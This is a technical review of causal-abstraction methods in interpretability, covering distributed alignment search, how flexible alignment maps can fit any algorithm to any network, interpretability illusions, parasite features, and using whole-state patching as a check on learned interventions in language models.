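An auditor of a nonlinear eraser also has to decide how much data to use. For LEACE, the theory predicts how quickly the remaining linear leakage shrinks as the fitting sample grows. No such prediction exists for Obliviator or the autoencoder, and the permutation tests show that a code can appear independent at one sample size and fail at another. The test sample should therefore be at least as large as the dataset that a later reader could learn from. This standard is hard to meet for an edit inside a language model, because the later layers learned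 from far more text than any of these tests used.

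## Learned swaps and the problem of unrestricted maps

Erasing a concept can show that a network depends on it, but not what the network computes with it. To test a claim about the computation, researchers write down an algorithm the network might be following, swap parts of activations between runs, and check whether the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. The test's results depend heavily on which changes of coordinates a researcher may use to define a part of an activation.

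### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the test with a network that has two inputs and should answer "true" only if both are true. The proposed algorithm copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, then answers "V₁ and V₂". The network receives 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes

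h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

An interchange intervention tests whether h₁ plays the role of V₁, which right answers alone don't show. It uses two inputs, a base (false, true) and a source (true, true). In the algorithm, copying V₁ from the source into the base makes both variables true, so the answer becomes "true". In the network, h₁ is 0.60 for the source and h₂ is 0.94 for the base. After the copy they add up to 1.54 and the network still outputs "false", so h₁ does not play the role of V₁.

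The problem is the choice of coordinates. The network's weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the activation back gives coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. Copying the first of these turns the base activation into the one for (true, true), and the network outputs "true". In these coordinates, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of all possible swaps that give the predicted answer, is 100%.

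The original coordinates also score well. Copying h₁ gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 base-source pairs, an IIA of 94%. A coordinate that mixes two variables can therefore score highly if the swaps that would expose the mixture are rare.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general condition for a network L and an algorithm H:

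τ(Run(L with edit i)) = Run(H with edit ω(i))

Here τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an edit to the network into an edit to the algorithm. Editing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the edit, applying it to the algorithm and running the algorithm. This must hold for every permitted edit, so the condition constrains the network's behavior under intervention as well as its normal behavior.

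An alignment map is the invertible function that re-expresses the activation before the swap, like the rotation in the example. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and they use a small circuit to show why the class matters. The circuit takes two pairs of inputs and computes whether both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and compares the results. The circuit stores whether the first pair matches as D₁, but it computes the final answer D₂ in one step from all four inputs, without storing whether the second pair matches.

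An invertible map can still define a new coordinate that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ agree and 0 otherwise, and this coordinate always equals the missing result for the second pair. In the new coordinates, the circuit meets the condition exactly. But an edit to one variable of the algorithm becomes a complicated operation on the circuit. To change the result for the first pair, an experimenter has to fix D₁ and also rewrite the rule that computes D₂.

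Philosophers had a similar worry long before neural networks could be edited. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we allow any mapping from physical states to computational states, the claim that a system carries out a particular computation becomes trivial. Many philosophers hoped that adding causal conditions would solve the problem.

### Distributed alignment search

Before 2023, researchers looked for each variable in a separate group of neurons and tried the groups one after another. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a rotation R instead. They demonstrated it on a larger version of the same-or-different task, called hierarchical equality. The network sees four objects w, x, y and z, each represented by a random vector, and has to compute

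(w = x) = (y = z)

The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers until they solved the task perfectly. The main candidate algorithm computes the left equality and the right equality, then compares them.

To train R, they first choose a layer and decide how many rotated coordinates to give each variable. They then draw a base such as (A, A, B, C), for which the correct answer is "false" because only the left pair matches, and a source such as (D, E, F, F), in which the left pair differs. If the algorithm takes the left equality from the source, both of its variables are false and its answer becomes "true". DAS makes the matching swap in the network by copying the rotated coordinates assigned to the left equality from source to base. The loss is

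L(R) = −Σ log p(y* | base, source, R)

where y* is the algorithm's answer after the swap and p is the probability that the network gives to that answer after its own swap. Gradient descent changes only R and leaves the network's weights alone. Other training examples copy the right equality, or take each equality from a different source.

The table shows the resulting IIA for a network with 16 units per layer and 8 coordinates per variable. Guessing would score about 0.50.

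| Algorithm and search method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both equalities, search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network computes both equalities in its first layer, in directions that do not line up with single neurons. The DAS figures are the best of three runs and come from the data used to train the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

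Even a perfect score may not show what the swapped coordinates contain. The researchers also studied a BERT model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found coordinates with an IIA of 1.00 for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. They then trained a second rotation inside those coordinates and could swap the identity of the first word alone, with an IIA of 0.98. The coordinates therefore held the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of 0.51, which suggests that this network does store the equality itself.

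In DAS, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this choice by using gradient descent to adjust a soft boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates along with the rotation.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

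1. The possible inputs can be numbered in a list, even an infinite one. This holds for texts and for digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation would make the rest of the network give that answer. No input has to produce this activation.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables one coordinate, in the right order of layers, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
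5. The network solves the task.

They also proved that transformers with random initial weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

The construction works because inputs produce at most countably many activations, out of a continuum of possible ones. The map φ can therefore give each activation that an input produces a different value in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so a lookup table can read any variable of the algorithm from it.

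A swap combines a coordinate from the source with the remaining coordinates from the base. Inputs don't normally produce such a combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation. Because the combination identifies both inputs, it determines the algorithm's output after the swap. The construction maps it to an unused activation from which the network produces that output. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, and small changes to it don't change the output, so there is a continuum of others to choose from.

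The two-input network shows how this works. Let φ turn the activation for (false, true) into the pair (0.3, 0.3) and the activation for (true, true) into (0.7, 0.7). Copying the first coordinate from the second pair into the first gives (0.7, 0.3). Now compare two algorithms that both give the right answer on every input:

- Algorithm A stores the first input in a variable V and answers "V and the second input".
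- Algorithm B stores in V whether the two inputs are equal, and answers "V and the first input".

For this swap, algorithm A gives "true" and algorithm B gives "false". To align the network with A, φ⁻¹ sends (0.7, 0.3) to the activation h = (1, 1), whose entries add up to 2, above the threshold of 1.8. To align it with B, φ⁻¹ sends the pair to h = (0, 1), whose entries add up to 1, below the threshold. No input produces either activation. Repeating this for the other swaps gives both algorithms an IIA of 100%. A rotation cannot send pairs to arbitrary activations in this way. It can align this network with A, but no rotation gives the predicted answer for every swap under B.

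The alignment map therefore performs the computation that the test is meant to find in the network. It identifies both inputs, looks up the algorithm's answer and selects an activation that makes the network produce that answer. Causal conditions don't rule this out, because the network does give the predicted answer after every edit.

Sutter and colleagues call the result an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could learn it from a limited sample or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

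### Experiments with more flexible maps

Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with three kinds of alignment map to see what happens in practice. The first leaves the activation unchanged, and they searched for the best neurons to swap. The second is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The third is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, which splits the activation into two halves and repeatedly adds a nonlinear function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same functions in reverse order recovers the original activation exactly.

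Each map was trained on 1.28 million swaps and tested on 10,000 new ones. With orthogonal maps, the scores for both equalities and for the left equality fell sharply by the third layer, matching the original finding. With a ten-layer RevNet, the scores were close to perfect at every layer. The conclusion that the network computes equality early therefore depends on the map being linear.

They then applied the method to untrained networks, which the theorem does not cover because they do not solve the task. A network with random weights still reached an IIA above 80% with the most complex RevNet. Such a score is possible because IIA counts only the answers given after a swap, when the alignment map could already have changed the activation.

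The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with all three maps, including the RevNet, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. The RevNet seems to have been too small to learn that map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the RevNet on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those swaps, but with the full training set it never exceeded 55% even on the training data. The network's activations still contained the information, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same activation. But activations with the same two equality values could be extremely close together, which makes them hard for a RevNet to separate. The result of a search with a flexible map therefore neither confirms nor rules out an algorithm.

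The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. Given "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", the model should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other name. Swapping in the value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver should change the answer to "Ben".

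Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, swapping half of the coordinates at the middle layer. Only the two larger models learned this task in training. With a RevNet as the map, the algorithm aligned almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. It aligned less well with the two smaller models after full training, even though these had learned some English.

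The 410-million-parameter model began to show some skill at the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet scored close to 100% at every step tested, including before the model's training began. RevNets with one or two layers reached that level only as the model's training progressed, and orthogonal maps came close only for the fully trained model.

### Evidence that favours linear maps

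Orthogonal maps followed the network's real ability more closely than the RevNets did. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of it.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task was to say whether, among six objects,

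(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

One algorithm evaluates the two brackets separately. The other checks x₃ = x₄ once and combines the result with "x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆". The researchers trained one network to follow each algorithm, using swaps during training to make each store the right variables in its second layer. With orthogonal maps at that layer, the correct algorithm scored perfectly in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in one and 0.65 in the other. With RevNets, the correct and wrong algorithms both scored close to 1.00.

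This is direct evidence that RevNets can't be used to tell the two algorithms apart. It is weaker evidence for linear maps, because the training had placed each variable in a fixed set of neurons, so a linear map was bound to suit these networks. Networks trained in the ordinary way may store variables differently.

Sutter and colleagues found a possible example when they trained a network on the same task without prescribing an algorithm. In its last two layers, the linear score for the two-bracket algorithm rose early in training and then fell, while the RevNet score stayed close to perfect. The network may have moved the variables from a linear encoding to a nonlinear one, or it may have stopped using them. The scores can't settle which happened, because a linear map would miss a nonlinear encoding and a RevNet could score well even if the network no longer used the variables. The researchers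 call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

It is uncertain how much a linear restriction would miss in large language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that they knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that had been shown to work through a nonlinear representation. But they cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. The same symbol at two positions then lies along one line, so no rotation can separate the two copies.

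Restricting the map to rotations doesn't always prevent misleading results. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with a 16-entry input, IIA stayed at chance for small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A wide layer contains so many random directions that a search can find some that happen to produce the desired answers. Linear swaps can also mislead in other ways.

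### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

One response is to limit the map's complexity, which revives the older dispute about how powerful a probe may be. The results on the 410-million-parameter model suggest that researchers could do this in practice by reporting the simplest map that reaches a given score and fitting the same class of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map scores equally well on the untrained copy, as the eight-layer RevNet did, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned. This comparison can rule out a class of maps, but it can't show that a map that passes captures the network's real algorithm.

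Testing on new inputs is another possible safeguard. In the main language-model experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, the RevNet no longer worked on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, the RevNet still achieved perfect alignment, and the orthogonal map scored reasonably high. The map for the untrained model had apparently relied on recognising particular names, as the proof's lookup table does.

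The equality experiments show the limits of this safeguard. Their objects were random vectors, so the test swaps almost never repeated an object from training, yet the RevNet still scored above 80% on an untrained network. A map can generalise by learning to solve the task itself, in this case by comparing vectors, so testing on new inputs exposes only maps that have memorised their examples. The fully trained language model's perfect score on new names is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the model follows the proposed algorithm.

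### Which changes of coordinates preserve a block's meaning

Another approach restricts how a map may mix variables but not how complex it may be. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study representations made of blocks, which are groups of coordinates that together encode one concept. Methods that learn such blocks can often recover each block as a whole but not its internal coordinates, so two trained models may describe the same concept with different numbers. Zaghw et al. ask which changes of coordinates are certain to preserve every block's causal meaning.

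They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every causal abstraction built on a given set of blocks if and only if it applies an invertible function within each block, then reorders the coordinates while keeping track of which block each belongs to. The function within a block can be arbitrarily nonlinear, but any change that mixes information between blocks will break at least one abstraction.

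The simplest case has two binary variables, each a block of its own. Let the new coordinates be

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂

where XOR is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. This change is invertible, so it loses no information. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁. The edit no longer sets one coordinate to a fixed value, and reading x₁ requires both new coordinates. The circuit of Geiger, Harding and Icard passed its test through the same kind of mixing, since the map built the missing variable by comparing D₁ with D₂.

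The condition does not separate linear maps from nonlinear ones. If every neuron is its own block, most rotations violate it, including the 20-degree rotation that DAS needs in the two-input example. If a whole layer is one block, even a RevNet satisfies it. Whether a map satisfies the condition thus depends on the starting blocks, which have to come from elsewhere. Zaghw and colleagues also assume that a valid abstraction already exists on those blocks. Their theorem shows when a swap keeps its meaning after a change of coordinates, but an auditor can't use it to check whether the swap had the claimed meaning in the first place.

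It is most useful for carrying an audited edit from one model to another. In a small synthetic experiment, the researchers trained autoencoders independently, fitted a map between corresponding blocks and used the map to transfer edits between them. The edits approximately kept their intended effects.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a network implements an algorithm. It instead tests whether two networks share an algorithm, without specifying the algorithm. The method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. If the two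 networks share an algorithm, neither set should be consistently closer.

They tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

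This test has a known correct answer, which most alignment studies lack. But it measures similarity by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's, so it still assumes linearity. On pretrained models it also needs an earlier analysis to identify the components that don't matter for the task, and a mistake in that analysis would carry over into the comparison.

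## How linear swaps can also mislead

Limiting the alignment map to rotations rules out the lookup tables that let a flexible map fit any algorithm to any network. But a successful swap, even along a single direction, can still change the output through a part of the activation that the network doesn't normally use. Some training objectives favour directions that do this.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

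Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with a tiny network that takes a number x and returns the same number:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also contains the input, but the output ignores it, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. The second unit is dormant, meaning it is zero for every input but would affect the output if it were not.

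A base input of 1 has activations (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 has activations (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from source to base gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between the disconnected and dormant directions, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 5, although h₃ still has its base value. This happens because the swap adds half of the difference in the first unit to the second unit, which changes the output.

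A transformer's MLP layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation don't affect anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in indirect object identification, where the model should complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP's hidden activation and another in the main activation after layer 8. They then swapped name positions to make the model choose the repeated name.

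The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the swap copies | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
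| Whole main activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the main activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the MLP's whole hidden activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of that reduction depended on the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, as in the tiny network.

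Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two real representations of name position whose effects normally cancel, and a swap along one of them stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their argument predicts a misleading direction in almost every MLP that lies between two communicating parts of a model.

The paper also connects the problem to editing facts stored in a model's weights. A swap along one direction has approximately the same effect as a rank-one edit, a simple change to the weights. Such an edit could therefore also work through a dormant pathway, which may explain why researchers can change a fact by editing layers that don't appear to store it.

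### The dispute over the word "illusion"

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that a direction can be faithful even if later layers ignore part of it. The inputs and earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, while the later weights determine which directions affect the output. These directions need not be the same, so removing the ignored part can also weaken a direction that the network uses.

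They demonstrated this on the tiny network. The direction of the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues regard as correct, splits into two pieces:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8)

The second piece does not affect the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. A swap that uses only the first piece raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full swap's increase from 1 to 5. By this test, the correct direction would count as an illusion.

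The 20% figure depends on leaving the first piece at its reduced length. Scaling it to length 1, as the usual swap formula requires, raises the output all the way to 5. The misleading direction then also passes, because its piece that affects the output points the same way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. The test therefore can't identify the correct direction in this network under either convention, which supports the general objection. It may be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs and different directions can leave different remainders.

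Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from language models weak. The learned MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the examples. They pointed out that the model's preference for the correct name can fall sharply without changing its answer. For example, the preference is roughly halved if the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter even if it can't change the answer alone.

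The experiment on facts had a more serious weakness. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only make the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues suspect it would not work for other facts.

The two groups' measurements largely agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the learned direction reached an accuracy of 70% in the main activation after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They would regard a well-supported case of the effect as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. That is reasonable for someone studying what the network can be made to do, but an auditor who wants to know how it handles ordinary inputs has more reason to rely on the −8% from copying the whole MLP activation.

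### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a broader problem that doesn't require any part of the activation to be disconnected or dormant. They start with two kinds of direction:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some feature from inputs that don't.
- A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way when an edit moves the activation far enough along it.

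A parasite feature arises when an alignment map uses one direction to drive another, although the network doesn't connect them. For example, a model may have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A swap that links them can make the model produce "are" instead of "is" after a feminine subject, even though English has no such rule and a competent model shouldn't follow one.

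For an invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate gives

g(h) = h + [r·(s − h)]w, with r·w = 1

A linear swap measures the difference between source and base along a vector r and moves the activation along a vector w. A rotation requires r = w, but a general linear map can use different vectors. Suppose the discriminative direction p and the steering direction q are perpendicular unit vectors. The map can then use r = p and w = p + λq, so a difference of d along p moves the activation by d along p and by λd along q.

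Suppose masculine subjects have values from −1.1 to −0.9 along p, and feminine subjects have values from 0.9 to 1.1. All have the value −2 along q, and the model writes a singular verb when the value along q is below −1 and a plural verb when it is above 1. With λ = 2, a swap from a feminine source into a masculine base adds between 3.6 and 4.4 along q, so the verb becomes plural. A swap between two masculine subjects changes that value by at most 0.4, so the verb stays singular.

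Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable λ exists whenever

gap/spread > (m + t)/(2c)

Here c is the minimum distance of each group from zero along p, and spread is the largest difference within a group. Along q, t is the threshold for changing the output, m is the largest absolute activation, and gap is the smallest distance between an activation and a threshold. In the example, the left side is 1/0.2 = 5 and the right side is 3/1.8, or about 1.7.

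Under this condition, swaps between groups change the output as intended and swaps within a group leave it unchanged. This matches the proposed algorithm on every swap if the unedited network already gives the algorithm's answers. It doesn't for the invented gender rule, since the unedited network gives feminine subjects singular verbs too. In that experiment, the researchers therefore trained swaps within a group to cause no change.

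Rotations are less prone to this problem because they can't amplify the difference. In the example, a rotation could turn at most half of the difference along p into movement along q, which is at most 1.1 and too little to get from −2 to 1. But Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations when the groups are far enough apart, which requires c > m + t and a limit on variation within each group.

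### Gender, carrying and other unrelated controls

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues enlarged the class of maps only slightly. Their map rotates the activation, applies a 2-by-2 linear map to the first two coordinates, and then swaps the first of the two resulting coordinates. The 2-by-2 map adds at most four numbers to a rotation that may have millions, but it allows r and w to differ.

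They trained such maps on Pythia-1B to make the gender of the subject control the number of the verb. In many layers, the maps had a strong effect on new sentences, generally stronger than that of rotations alone. In GPT-2 Medium, however, rotations did just as well. The best rotation multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 12, so allowing only rotations did not prevent this effect in that model.

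The second task was two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which solves over 99% of the problems. One hypothesis, from an earlier benchmark, was that the model stores whether the ones digits produce a carry. They do in 27 + 64 = 91, so swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this change reliably, but the slightly larger class could.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether the model used the two coordinates by removing them at layer 20, where the swap worked best. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces at the same layer, accuracy averaged 99.12%. The learned subspace may contribute a little, but the model can add almost as well without it. This is strong evidence that the swap did not find the model's main carry variable. It isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes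 compensate for a missing component.

The researchers also moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional subspace and recorded the outputs. In both tasks, one diagonal separated the inputs and the perpendicular diagonal separated the outputs, as expected if the map had joined two unrelated directions. With ordinary subject-verb agreement, each unedited activation lay in the region that produced its own output.

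In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. Every version was at least 96.6% accurate, even though a real carry variable should change the answer by 10, because carrying affects the tens digit. Adding 7, for example, has nothing to do with carrying, so the success with 10 is weak evidence for a carry variable.

Linear swaps can mislead even when they are tested on new inputs. In a further task, a swap made the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether Llama described the sentence as positive or negative. With nouns and adjectives that weren't used to fit the map, the swap still multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 on average. The directions for topic and sentiment were both general features of the model, so the false connection between them generalised too.

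The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent in the network, but the paper gives only informal conditions for this. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, while a carry and the tens digit are related, so the carry case relies on the removal test and the other experiments. A carry variable could still exist in the model in a nonlinear form.

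### The whole activation as a reference

In GPT-2's MLP, the warning sign was that part of an activation had a larger effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, developed this comparison into a general method. They use whole-state patching as the reference, which copies the entire activation at a site from the source run. This patching involves no training, so its effect can't come from a training objective.

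Each effect is a change in the log-odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. T is the change from replacing the whole input, G the change from whole-state patching at a site, and e the change from a learned swap there. At the readout, the last activation before the model produces its output, G always equals T because no other information reaches the output. At a single position in an earlier layer, the rest of the sentence can still affect the answer, so researchers have to measure G.

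A first-order approximation, which treats the output as a linear function of small changes in the activation, explains how a part can exceed the whole. Let Δ = s − h be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the log-odds. A swap along a direction d of length 1 then has the effect

e(d) ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

Swapping the whole activation has the effect w·Δ. If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to this total. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others is negative.

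Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in two dimensions with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole swap has an effect of 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.924, 0.383), has an effect of 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207. Swapping only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects sum to 1.

The swap along the halfway direction changes the activation by (0.854, 0.354). The source and base don't differ in the second coordinate, so the edit introduces a change that wasn't in the data. The concept lies entirely along the first coordinate, so the swap's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the concept better. If w is (0, 1) instead, we have the disconnected and dormant pair again, where the whole swap has no effect but a swap along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

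More generally, if θ is the angle between w and Δ and is less than 90°, the largest possible effect of one direction, divided by the effect of the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The formula gives 1.207 at 45°. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° at the readout on tasks with two possible answers, and at that angle the formula gives about 3.3. In real models, swapping along a learned direction can therefore have a much larger effect than swapping the whole activation.

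Over many pairs of inputs, the average effect of a direction d is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ). The effect of whole-state patching is the sum of M's eigenvalues, and the largest effect of any single direction is M's largest eigenvalue. Researchers can compute both before training anything. On the two-answer tasks, a prediction from the angle alone was typically within 2.1% to 5.6% of the largest effect found, depending on the model.

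### How the training objective changes the result

The network determines the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction's effect falls. Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective effect-seeking if it keeps rewarding a larger effect. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, does this until the model gives the intended answer a probability close to 1. A target-aimed objective is lowest at a chosen effect T. For example, the squared error (e − T)², where e is the effect, penalises an effect above T as much as one equally far below it.

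One experiment compared objectives at the readout in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same form of edit and the same starting directions for each objective. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction could produce an effect clearly above T, and DAS with cross-entropy learned such a direction in 1,096 of them. Its median effect ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T across models. With squared error, the learned effect was typically within 3.0% of T. Since only the objective changed, the function class can't explain the difference.

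One alternative explanation is that the inputs differ in more than the target concept. If another difference pushed the answer the other way, it would reduce the effect of whole-state patching, and a direction that excluded it could legitimately have a larger effect. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs of sentences that differed only in the grammatical number of the subject. DAS with cross-entropy still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before.

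Inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region measured in six smaller models. The median excess was only 0.14T, but it was much larger at some sites. In a film review processed by Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole activation of the verb at layer 10 had an effect of 0.09T, while swapping along the learned direction had an effect of 0.86T.

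Much of the excess came from attention. A learned edit can make the last word attend more strongly to the edited position, even where copying the whole activation leaves that attention low. Holding attention at its unedited values removed 58% of the total excess, but only 10% of the effect of copying the whole activation.

With the squared error aimed at T, the learned directions still had larger effects than whole-state patching at these sites, by a median of 0.09T, because one position normally produces only part of the total effect. The learned effects stayed close to G when the same loss was aimed at G for each site.

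These results also change how one should read the CausalGym benchmark, in which DAS had the strongest raw effect, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching at every published model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's code exchanges the base and source positions, which matters in 19 of its 29 tasks. Correcting this raised the scores of linear probes and difference-in-means close to those of whole-state patching on those tasks, so the published scores had understated the simpler methods. DAS still scored above whole-state patching on all 19 tasks at each of the five model sizes they re-ran.

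### Matching the whole output distribution

Bao and colleagues proposed a different objective in 2026. Their method, Concept DAS (CDAS), keeps the swap from DAS but trains it by distribution matching: the swap should reproduce the probabilities that the unedited network gives to every possible next token on the source input. If p is the distribution after the swap, q is the distribution on the source input and m is their average, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

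½KL(p ‖ m) + ½KL(q ‖ m)

KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero when the two match, so making the intended answer more likely than it was in the source run increases the loss, whereas the same change would lower a cross-entropy loss.

In tests by Tanyel and Ayvaz, the remedy, CDAS, worked well on average at the readout. Its median effect ranged from 0.91T to 1.06T across the fourteen models. But individual results ranged from −0.15T to 1.95T, because the best match to a whole distribution may not have the right effect on two particular answers.

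CDAS was less successful inside the network. Whole-state patching had no clearly positive effect at 4,630 sites, even in combination with another region of the same layer. DAS with cross-entropy still had a significant effect, larger than that of whole-state patching, at 4,300 of these sites, and CDAS did at 3,720. CDAS had these effects because its target is the output of the complete source run, even at a site that contributes nothing to that output.

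### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the following check for any learned swap:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Use the larger of its effect alone and the effect it adds when combined with one other region of the same layer. They call this value G*.
2. Report the ratio e/G*. If it is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
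3. If G* is not clearly above zero but e is, don't take e as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. This check takes at most five edited runs per pair of inputs and no further training. The table shows the results for DAS with cross-entropy in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects given as multiples of T. Four rows come from a film review, and the row for "very" comes from a sentence about a doctor.

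| Site | Learned effect e | G* | e/G* | Share of e removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.102 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | not reported | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | not reported | 12% |

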